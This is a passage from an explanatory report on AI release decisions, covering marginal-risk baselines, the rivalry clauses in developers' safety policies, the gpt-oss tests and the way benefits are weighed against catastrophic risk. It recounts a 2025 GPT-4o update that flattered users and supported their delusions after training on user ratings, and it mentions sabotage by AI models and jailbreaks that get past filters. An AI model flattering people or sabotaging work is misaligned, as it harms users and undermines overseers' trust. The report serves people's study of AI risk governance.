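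Benefits were uneven. Frequent users valued AI much more than occasional ones, and men valued it more than women. Income made little difference, and the researchers found no clear effect of a college education. In the adoption data behind the March estimate, 44% of adults didn't use generative AI. They received none of this surplus, but a pandemic or a large cyberattack could harm them as much as anyone.

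The main limitation for a release decision is that survey respondents considered giving up every AI tool at once, so a company can't use their answers as the value of its next model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the typical user could replace one tool with another fairly easily.

Suppose 20 million Americans use a new model, and each would want $3 a month to go back to the next best one. The benefit of the release would then be $720 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $172 billion. Researchers could measure this by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up one model while keeping the rest. Before release, researchers could lend the model to volunteers for a few weeks and then ask what they would pay to keep it. This would probably give a smaller figure, because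 people usually offer less to buy something than they would accept to give it up.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies already have a faster way to measure what users want, which is to give a new version to a small group and see whether those people prefer it. OpenAI relied on such a test in April 2025 when it released an update that it had to withdraw within days.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the update's changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

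Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), although its staff had been discussing the danger for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. But experienced staff also talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off.

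OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had misgivings they couldn't quantify. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day.

The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that releasing the new version was "the wrong call".

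The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). If 10,000 people compare two versions and 55% prefer the new one, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A tester who says the model feels wrong has no comparable figure, so developers can end up ignoring the doubt. But the 55% figure only measures which answers people liked, not whether those answers were good for them.

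Part of the measured benefit may have come from the harm itself, flattery, which pleases people and can raise a model's ratings. OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model, so they were a poor independent check on it. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating records how someone feels about one answer, so it can miss an unhealthy reliance on a chatbot, which can take weeks to develop.

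The consumer surplus surveys can also count dependence as a benefit. If someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot refused $500 to give it up for a month, the researchers would record a large benefit.

OpenAI could also have taken an extra week to look into the testers' concern. Users would have waited one more week for a slightly more likeable chatbot. Even a vague doubt can easily justify a short delay, though it may seem too weak to justify cancelling an update.

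The right choice is clearer in hindsight than it was when OpenAI had to decide. Testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and a company that acted on every doubt would hold back many improvements. OpenAI still decided to give such doubts more weight. It promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

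### Commercial gain and public benefit

Companies have an interest in trusting signs that users like a product. Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic's frontier argument, which treats the company's success as good for the public because sales pay for leading models, and those models make its beneficial work possible. Critics object that almost anything that helps Anthropic compete can then count as a benefit to the world.

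thezvi gives Anthropic real credit for several items on its August list but says the company "cannot be objective about this". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and argues that Anthropic's talk of danger is a form of marketing and its call to slow the frontier protects it from competitors. Commercial motives are a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

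*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) raises a more serious objection, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic says it has to compete in order to develop safety practices that others will adopt. If Benton is right, competition also limits how good those practices can be.

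Anthropic says that the benefits in its policy are benefits to the world, and that outsiders can examine the evidence. Co-founder Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to the Public Benefit Report that she doesn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if nobody has estimated the size of the benefits, readers still can't compare them with the risks.

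The surveys give developers a better defence. American users got benefits worth an estimated $172 billion a year from generative AI, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on it in 2025. If users keep most of the value, the customers of a company that earns a lot from its products probably benefit much more than the company does.

That holds for the industry as a whole, but it can fail for a single release. Suppose 5 million of the 20 million people who each gain $3 a month from a new model switch from a rival's $20 monthly subscription to the developer's at the same price. The developer takes in $1.2 billion a year, all of it at the rival's expense, while users gain $720 million. If the new model were better by only 10 cents a month and the same people still switched, users would gain $24 million a year and the developer would still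 take in $1.2 billion.

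## Arguing that the capability is already available elsewhere

Developers argue that releasing a model adds little danger if criminals can already use a rival's. Whether it does depends on which existing tools the developer counts, and on whether criminals would still have those tools if the developer held its own model back. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since a new model helps users little if a rival already sells one nearly as good.

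### Choosing what to compare a model with

The baseline is what people could use if the developer didn't release its model. In the earlier uplift trial example, 5 in 100 amateurs could break into a practice network with a search engine, and 30 in 100 could with the model. Suppose that model is Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finder, and researchers repeat the trial with other tools. These figures are invented too.

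| What amateurs have instead of Lockpick | Share who break in | Uplift from Lockpick |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 5% | 25 points |
| A rival's closed model, with its filters working | 8% | 22 points |
| The best open-weight model | 18% | 12 points |
| The rival's closed model, after a jailbreak | 27% | 3 points |
| A stronger model that a rival may release in six months | 32% | None |

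If the developer treats an uplift of more than 10 points as dangerous, Lockpick counts as dangerous in the first three comparisons but not in the last two.

Search engines and textbooks change slowly, so using them as the baseline makes it easy to compare models over several years. But once everyone has better tools, this baseline exaggerates how much any one release changes. Open-weight models give the firmest evidence of what criminals already have, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

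A rival's closed model is a less reliable baseline because the rival can fix a jailbreak, ban suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that cites a closed model to justify publishing its own weights permanently releases a capability that the rival could still have taken away.

Models that rivals may release soon are the weakest baseline, because the release may come late or with strong safeguards. Anthropic's pause in November delayed models that competitors had good reason to expect. Even if the forecast is accurate, releasing first adds risk until the rival's model arrives. In the earlier example, Lockpick adds 20 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack if it is the only such model, and 2 in 10,000 if a rival has released a similar one. If the rival's release is six months away, Lockpick adds 10 in 10,000 in the first half of the year and 1 in 10,000 in the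 second. The total of 11 in 10,000 is above the company's ceiling of 10.

The same forecast can instead support an early restricted release, rather than giving the model to everyone at once. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before the ability to attack becomes widely available. If criminals will soon have a model like Lockpick, hospitals and software companies should get it first.

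In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, the measured uplift depended on the baseline. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but 1.5 times as high as people with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic used the internet as its baseline and applied the stronger protections.

Most companies avoid this problem by fixing the baseline for their thresholds at a past date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023 and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year, but no expertise. The baseline for Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.4, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so Anthropic's baseline for novel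 weapons includes it, but OpenAI's baseline for known weapons does not.

In contrast, Meta (2025) defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who had textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". That baseline rises whenever any company releases a more capable model. A model could let amateurs do twice as much as they could in 2023 and still show no uplift, if another developer had released an equally good model the month before.

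### What the clauses about rivals allow

A fixed date settles whether a model counts as dangerous. Several companies then let their rivals' behaviour affect what they do about it.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to other developers only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, according to GovAI, was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader. A footnote in version 2.2 covered reckless rivals that were about to pass a threshold as well as those that already had, so Anthropic could lower its required safeguards on the basis of a forecast. The footnote set no limit on how far the safeguards might be lowered, but in it Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

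Version 3 has no general requirement to relax, so its clause covers the argument instead. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must cover four more topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
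- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or building stronger ones;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The policy doesn't define "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is one of the two people whose decision would need approval. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be moderate, it doesn't have to cover the four extra topics, even if a comparison with rivals influenced the decision, but it still needs the approval if that comparison played a major role.

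The new clause also changes Anthropic's incentives. GovAI points out that the old footnote would have given the company a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't, since that was the only way to continue without the required safeguards. Anthropic can now continue without making that claim, and because relying heavily on it involves the board and the Trust, the company has some reason to play down how much rivals affected its decision.

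Three of Anthropic's other commitments can raise its standards, depending on where its competitors stand. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

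The first two commitments became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research. But neither applies if even one rival is close behind and doesn't show that its models are safe, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful.

#### OpenAI's conditions

The Preparedness Framework sets tighter conditions than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It can reduce its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

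Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it. One problem is that the least careful developer sets the minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. It would mainly have to judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, which is easier to conclude when the rival's release is more dangerous.

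Another part of the framework, which gets less attention but may matter more, applies to ordinary releases. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one of its standard inputs is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with public evidence of those models' safeguards. A rival's release can therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this affected the result.

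Google DeepMind kept a similar option. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said that some safeguards would benefit society much less if other companies didn't use them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether those companies did.

#### Meta's test of uniqueness

In its 2025 framework, Meta defined risk partly by what rival models could already do. A model could reach the Critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning the attack would not occur without that particular model.

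Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide an amateur through an attack, and no other tool can. If either model didn't exist, the amateur could use the other, so neither uniquely enables the attack. But the attack would be impossible if neither model existed.

Meta also had a High level, which barred release of any model that gave significant uplift. But its uplift studies could let the control group use existing AI models, so a model that only matched a rival's might show no uplift. A large drop in the cost of an attack could still count as a new danger, because Meta asked whether an attacker could already cause the same harm at the same scale and cost.

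In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with a version it describes as more rigorous (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is rated High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, whether or not other models could do the same. The baseline is now what people could do with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI. Meta kept the words "uniquely enable" for one of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level.

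Under the old rules, Meta might have released Lockpick without special safeguards once a rival had a similar model, but the new rules would require safeguards that reduced Lockpick's risk to moderate or lower. Meta still tests comparable models from other developers and reports the results, but mainly as context.

| Policy | How rivals' models matter | Main limit | Would the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|
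| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May lower required safeguards | Rival's conduct must pose a serious risk to the world | Yes, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | May help justify going ahead | Extra analysis, and sometimes approval by the board and the Trust | Yes, in the Risk Report |
| OpenAI, formal clause | May lower required safeguards | Must stay more protective than the rival | Yes, OpenAI must announce it |
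| OpenAI, routine review | One input when judging whether safeguards are sufficient | None stated | Not necessarily |
| Meta, 2025 | Part of the definition of danger | Significant uplift still barred release | Not necessarily |
| Meta, 2026 | Context, and part of one Critical test | High models need safeguards even if rivals match them | Partly, through published comparisons |

#### Whether anyone has used them

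There is no public sign that any developer has formally invoked one of these clauses to weaken its safeguards. GovAI noted that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it replaced version 2.2. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that no careful developer had yet had to stop while careless ones continued. OpenAI would have had to announce any use of its clause. When Astra reached the Critical level in September, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards.

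Meta defended the April 2026 release of its model Muse Spark in a similar way. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), the company said that its layered safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. It didn't base that conclusion on what rivals had released.

This is good evidence about the formal clauses, because invoking one would normally leave a public trace. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's routine review or Meta's old definition of danger, because staff could take rivals' models into account in every assessment without invoking anything.

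### The 2024 framework for marginal risk

The most influential method for making this argument properly comes from a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that studies often showed a model helping with something harmful without asking whether people could already do it. They proposed six steps, which Lockpick can illustrate:

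1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. For Lockpick, this might be criminal gangs using unknown flaws to shut down hospitals.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the open model. Gangs already attack hospitals with stolen passwords and older tools.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and police work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Researchers would test whether gangs get further with Lockpick than with search engines or closed models, and whether the existing defences still stop them.
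5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Hospitals might use Lockpick to find the flaws first, but some have old equipment that nobody can update.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly hospitals would install repairs.

The steps make it harder to either exaggerate or dismiss the danger. Besides showing that other tools exist, a developer has to show that its model adds little to them and that defences can handle whatever it does add. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models, which doesn't mean that the risk was low.

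The framework is designed to assess one kind of threat at one point in time. It doesn't set an acceptable level of marginal risk, and it has no step for adding up the effects of many releases.

The US government used the same idea a few months later. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises on communications policy, whether the government should restrict open-weight models. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency compared the risks and benefits of publishing weights with those of closed models and other existing technology.

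The NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, so uncertain evidence would lead to release. Anthropic's approach to Opus 4 a year later would lead to more protection given the same evidence, because it put the burden on those who wanted weaker safeguards.

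If monitoring turns up new evidence, a government can tighten its rules to prevent the next release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The agency's approach therefore works best if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for officials to anticipate them.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, pointing out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were released.

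Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, OpenAI needed to know what a capable attacker could modify these models to do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a model based on the access attackers will have. For open weights, that includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on practice hacking contests. They had OpenAI's training tools and expertise, which few attackers could match.

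They then made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its High level in both subjects. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version didn't reach the High level.

The second comparison was with open-weight models from other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The researchers found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but didn't substantially advance them. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any harmful fine-tuning. That strengthens OpenAI's case, since an attacker could have fine-tuned those models too.

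The comparison with o3 is about absolute risk, since it supports the claim that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold, whatever other companies had released. Only the comparison with other open models is about marginal risk. If gpt-oss had reached the High level, OpenAI couldn't have released it just by showing that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous. It would have needed either to have adequate safeguards or to invoke its formal clause and meet the conditions. Because gpt-oss was below the threshold, its release shows little about how much weight OpenAI would give to rivals' models if one of its own reached High.

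Outside reviewers, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined the method before the release. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper and some unpublished details about its data and tests. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. It ran new analyses and reported some results more clearly. The reviewers could improve the evidence, but OpenAI decided which advice to follow and whether to release the models.

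OpenAI's marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss is one of the most careful that a developer has published, but it has two gaps. The tests measured what the models could do in August 2025, which OpenAI treats as a lower bound on their capabilities. And if users later find a way to get more capability from a closed model, its developer can respond, but OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers.

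The tests also compared how capable the models are, but risk depends on how many people can use that capability. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still increase the risk if it is cheaper, easier to run or more widely known.

### Holding part of a capability back

OpenAI faced an earlier version of this decision with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because it feared that people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

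At each stage, OpenAI considered how people were using the versions already available and how soon others might build and publish a similar model. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer stop a determined person from getting a model of that size. Gokaslan and Cohen said their version would take about $50,000 of cloud computing to reproduce.

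In *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), OpenAI reported a survey in which people rated how credible the model's text was on a scale of 10:

| Version | Release | Credibility score | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | May 2019 | 6.07 | Not given |
| 774 million parameters | August 2019 | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | November 2019 | 6.91 | 0.19 |

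The full model was only slightly more convincing than the August version, but its increase over the May version was 0.84, more than four times as large. OpenAI's own earlier releases had raised the baseline against which the full model was compared.

OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. This could mean that the original fear was exaggerated, that the smaller versions weren't good enough to be worth misusing, or that nobody had detected the misuse. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the model and work on ways to detect its text. It was probably more useful for preparing than for keeping the technology from spreading.

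In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead of delaying the model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

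Kimi K3.1 Pro is 48 points more capable at hacking than its predecessor and 9.5 points less capable than the model Moonshot could have released. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain.

Removing the data is harder to undo than a filter, which users of an open-weight model can leave out. An attacker with suitable data could still try to teach the model what it never learned. But much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming, which may be why the score fell so little. The next developer to publish weights can now use 81% as its baseline. If its model scores 84%, the developer can say its model adds only 3 points to what anyone can already download.

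### When small additions become large

Suppose each new model adds 5% to the existing danger. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but after fifteen releases the danger is about 2.08 times its original level (1.05^15).

If each release raises the danger by 5% over the level left by the one before, a rule that permits any increase of up to 5% will never block a release, because the baseline rises each time. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 20% on the total increase, the first three releases would bring the danger to 1.16 times its original level, and the fourth would bring it to 1.22 and break the limit. A fixed baseline is safer but can seem unfair to the fourth developer, whose model is no more dangerous than the ones before it.

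Each additional model may add less danger than the one before, because criminals need only one good model. If the first release adds 5% to the danger, the second 2.5%, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total increase never goes much above 10%. Better defences could also reduce the danger between releases. Fifteen models that do the same thing are therefore much less worrying than fifteen that are each slightly better than the last. Frontier models tend to be better than the last, since a developer has little reason to release one that doesn't improve on what people already have.

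#### When each developer cites the other

The argument can go wrong with only two companies. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of the $50 billion attack was 50 in 10,000 with no model like Lockpick, 70 with one such model and 72 with two. Suppose Lockpick's developer and a rival are both about to release. Each assumes that the other will go ahead, so each puts its own marginal risk at 2 in 10,000.

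Together, the two companies have accepted responsibility for raising the risk by 4 in 10,000, but their releases raise it by 22 in 10,000, and neither company has counted the remaining 18. Each company's calculation is correct if the other's decision is already fixed, but both decisions are still open.

One way to divide the risk is to average over the possible orders of release. A company adds 20 in 10,000 if it releases first and 2 if it releases second, so its average share, which economists call the Shapley value, is 11. The two shares add up to the full 22, and each is above the ceiling of 10 that both companies had seemed to meet. No developer's policy requires this calculation, although requiring it would stop companies from using each other's releases to excuse their own.

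#### Whether holding back would change anything

The developers' best reply is that the decision should depend on how much holding the model back would reduce the risk, not on their fair share of the blame. If the rival really will release its model, holding Lockpick back lowers the risk only from 72 to 70 in 10,000, and people lose whatever is better about Lockpick. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for replacing its old policy.

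The reply is strong when a comparable open-weight model is already on thousands of computers. It is weaker when the rival hasn't released its model yet, because the developer has to estimate how likely a release is. If the probability is 90%, Lockpick adds an average of 3.8 in 10,000. If it is 50%, Lockpick adds an average of 11 in 10,000, which is over the ceiling. The developer would have to be at least 56% confident that the rival will release its model to stay within the ceiling.

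Holding back might also influence the rival. Suppose the rival will release if Lockpick's developer does, but there is a 20% chance that it will hold back if the developer holds back. Holding back would then lower the risk by 22 in 10,000 if the rival followed and by 2 in 10,000 if it didn't, for an average of 6 in 10,000. That is three times the marginal risk the developer would calculate if it assumed the rival would release regardless. A company that believes its example can improve other companies' safety practices, as Anthropic does, should expect its example to have some effect on release decisions too.

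A developer should measure benefits against the same baseline it uses for risks. Once a rival's model is available, Lockpick's marginal risk is 2 in 10,000, which lowers its expected harm from $100 million a year to $10 million. But hospitals and banks can also use the rival's model, so Lockpick no longer brings them the full $1,000 million in benefits. If the rival's model already provides 99.5% of that value, Lockpick adds only $5 million, which is less than the expected harm.

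## Comparing the two sides and reaching a verdict

Once a developer has estimated the harm and benefit of a release, it needs a rule for turning the estimates into a decision. The four main candidates can lead to different decisions about the same model.

Suppose a new model for biological research brings benefits of $5 billion a year but adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a pandemic that would do $16 trillion of damage. (The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about that much.) The expected harm is $3.2 billion a year. If the developer waits three months, it can add a safeguard that halves the extra probability.

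### Four rules and who uses them

Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year with no weighing, the model has to wait for the safeguard, whatever its benefits.

Under a test of expected net benefit, the developer may release the model today, because $5 billion is more than $3.2 billion.

Some developers could combine the two by applying the ceiling first and then weighing benefits against risks. They would have to delay the model's release until the safeguard was ready, and would still have to withhold it if its benefits were worth less than the remaining $1.6 billion of expected harm.

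The last rule, reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, comes from British safety law. Even when the risk is tolerable, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. An English court set out this test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. In this example, the safeguard prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm every year, while waiting for it means a one-time loss of $1.25 billion in benefits, so the developer must wait.

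| Rule | Release today? | Release with the safeguard? | Who appears to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | No | Yes | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI |
| Expected net benefit | Yes | Yes | Anthropic since February 2026, with some minimum safeguards |
| Ceiling, then weighing | No | Yes | Microsoft in its 2025 policy |
| As far as reasonably practicable | No | Yes, unless another cheap safeguard is available | No major developer in full |

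Amazon sets no numerical limit on risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". The Future of Life Institute compared policies published up to September 2025 and found that xAI, in addition to its numerical limit on dangerous requests, required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

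Anthropic's policy has the clearest net-benefit aim, to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Anthropic also applied this idea to safeguards in its February 2026 Risk Report, when it considered extending its biological filters to cover more of the work involved in designing novel weapons. It worried that broad filters would hold back useful research and said it wasn't clear that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test.

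Anthropic's approach is close to the British rule, but the burden of proof is different. A British employer must show that a safeguard's drawbacks are grossly disproportionate before refusing it, whereas Anthropic left the filters as they were because it was unsure. It later judged the balance differently, and by the time of Mythos 5 it had imposed what thezvi calls "draconian" filters on biology.

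#### How high to set a ceiling

A company that chooses a ceiling on risk still has to decide where to put it. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS compared government guidance and company policies and considered probabilities from 0.01% a year down to 0.00000001%, a millionfold range. IAPS also applied its limits to the risk before safeguards, so they work better for deciding which models need strong protection than which protected models to release.

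Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The biology model has the same probability of contributing to a pandemic that could kill millions. By that standard, the developer would need a ceiling much lower than 1 in 5,000, and probably lower than 1 in 10,000.

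### The break-even probability

A developer that weighs benefits can find the break-even probability with one division:

break-even added probability per year = yearly benefit ÷ damage from the catastrophe

For the biology model, the break-even probability is $5 billion divided by $16 trillion, or about 1 in 3,200. The developer then only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower. The release would pass at 1 in 5,000 but fail at 1 in 2,000, where the expected harm would be $8 billion.

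Errors in the estimates can change the verdict. If the benefits turn out to be half as large, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 6,400 and the release fails the test. If the pandemic would do ten times as much damage, as Anthropic expects of a novel weapon compared with COVID-19, it falls to 1 in 32,000. The developer should also use a net probability, subtracting any reduction in pandemic risk that comes from the model helping researchers develop vaccines.

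Anthropic used similar arithmetic in its August 2026 Risk Report. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says that a 1% yearly probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If such an event caused $16 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $160 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the $172 billion that American users were estimated to gain from all generative AI tools combined, so no single model could plausibly justify raising the yearly probability by a full percentage point.

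In its February report, Anthropic said it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritise, and sometimes reasons informally. It measured the harm of sabotage by AI models by how much the sabotage would increase other dangers. If sabotage makes a later catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm is about half the catastrophe's. If that catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, sabotage would add 1 in 2,000, which is above the break-even for the biology model. Anthropic could have used this method to calculate a break-even, but it didn't publish one.

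### Why passing is not enough

A positive answer shows only that releasing the model is better than never releasing it. The developer of the biology model has at least two other options, and both are better in the first year than releasing the model without the safeguard.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release today without the safeguard | $5 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
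| Wait three months, then release with the safeguard | $3.75 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Release today and add the safeguard after three months | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

Waiting for the safeguard forgoes $1.25 billion in benefits but prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so its net benefit is $750 million higher than that of releasing without it. The advantage grows if the model stays on sale for longer. Over two years, waiting nets $5.95 billion, compared with $3.6 billion for releasing without the safeguard.

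With this safeguard and a one-year horizon, waiting is better only if the added probability is above 1 in 8,000. At 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would have less harm to prevent, so the developer would net $3.4 billion by releasing immediately and $3.15 billion by waiting.

The option in the last row of the table has the best calculated result, and it will tempt any company with a finished model. That result depends on three assumptions. The developer must be able to add the safeguard later, which rules out open weights. Staff must finish the safeguard on time, even though the model is already earning money. The three months without it must also do no lasting damage. If attackers could learn everything they needed in that time, the added probability might stay at 0.02% for the rest of the year. The net benefit would then be $1.8 billion, the same as if the safeguard had never been added.

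A developer that takes its net-benefit test seriously should therefore publish the options it rejected. If it reports only that its chosen release passes the test, outsiders can't tell whether it gave up $750 million of public benefit to launch three months early.

### What expected value leaves out

In an expected value calculation, a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $16 trillion is equal to a certain loss of $3.2 billion. An insurer can reason this way because it insures thousands of houses and can use profits from good years to pay for losses in bad ones. The world cannot average out a catastrophe in the same way, because it has only one civilisation.

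Withholding a safe model is also an easier mistake to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A developer that withholds a safe model can release it the next month, and people lose a month of benefits. If it releases a model that contributes to a pandemic, withdrawing the model won't undo the deaths. Waiting therefore has extra value whenever the developer expects to learn something from it.

Suppose the developer thinks the added probability is equally likely to be 0.002% or 0.2%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.02%, which passes, but the average is about 0.1%, which gives an expected harm of $16 billion and fails badly. If a three-month experiment could show which figure was right, and the developer released the model only if it was the lower one, the net benefit in the first year would average about $1.76 billion.

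Often no such experiment exists. Experts' estimates for novel weapons differ so widely that the choice of average is partly arbitrary. One alternative is to avoid the largest possible regret. Holding the model back loses $4.68 billion of net benefit if the true figure is 0.002%, while releasing it causes a net loss of $27 billion if the figure is 0.2%, so a developer following this rule would hold it back. But the rule makes the highest risk estimate decisive, so anyone who can add a high enough estimate can block the release.

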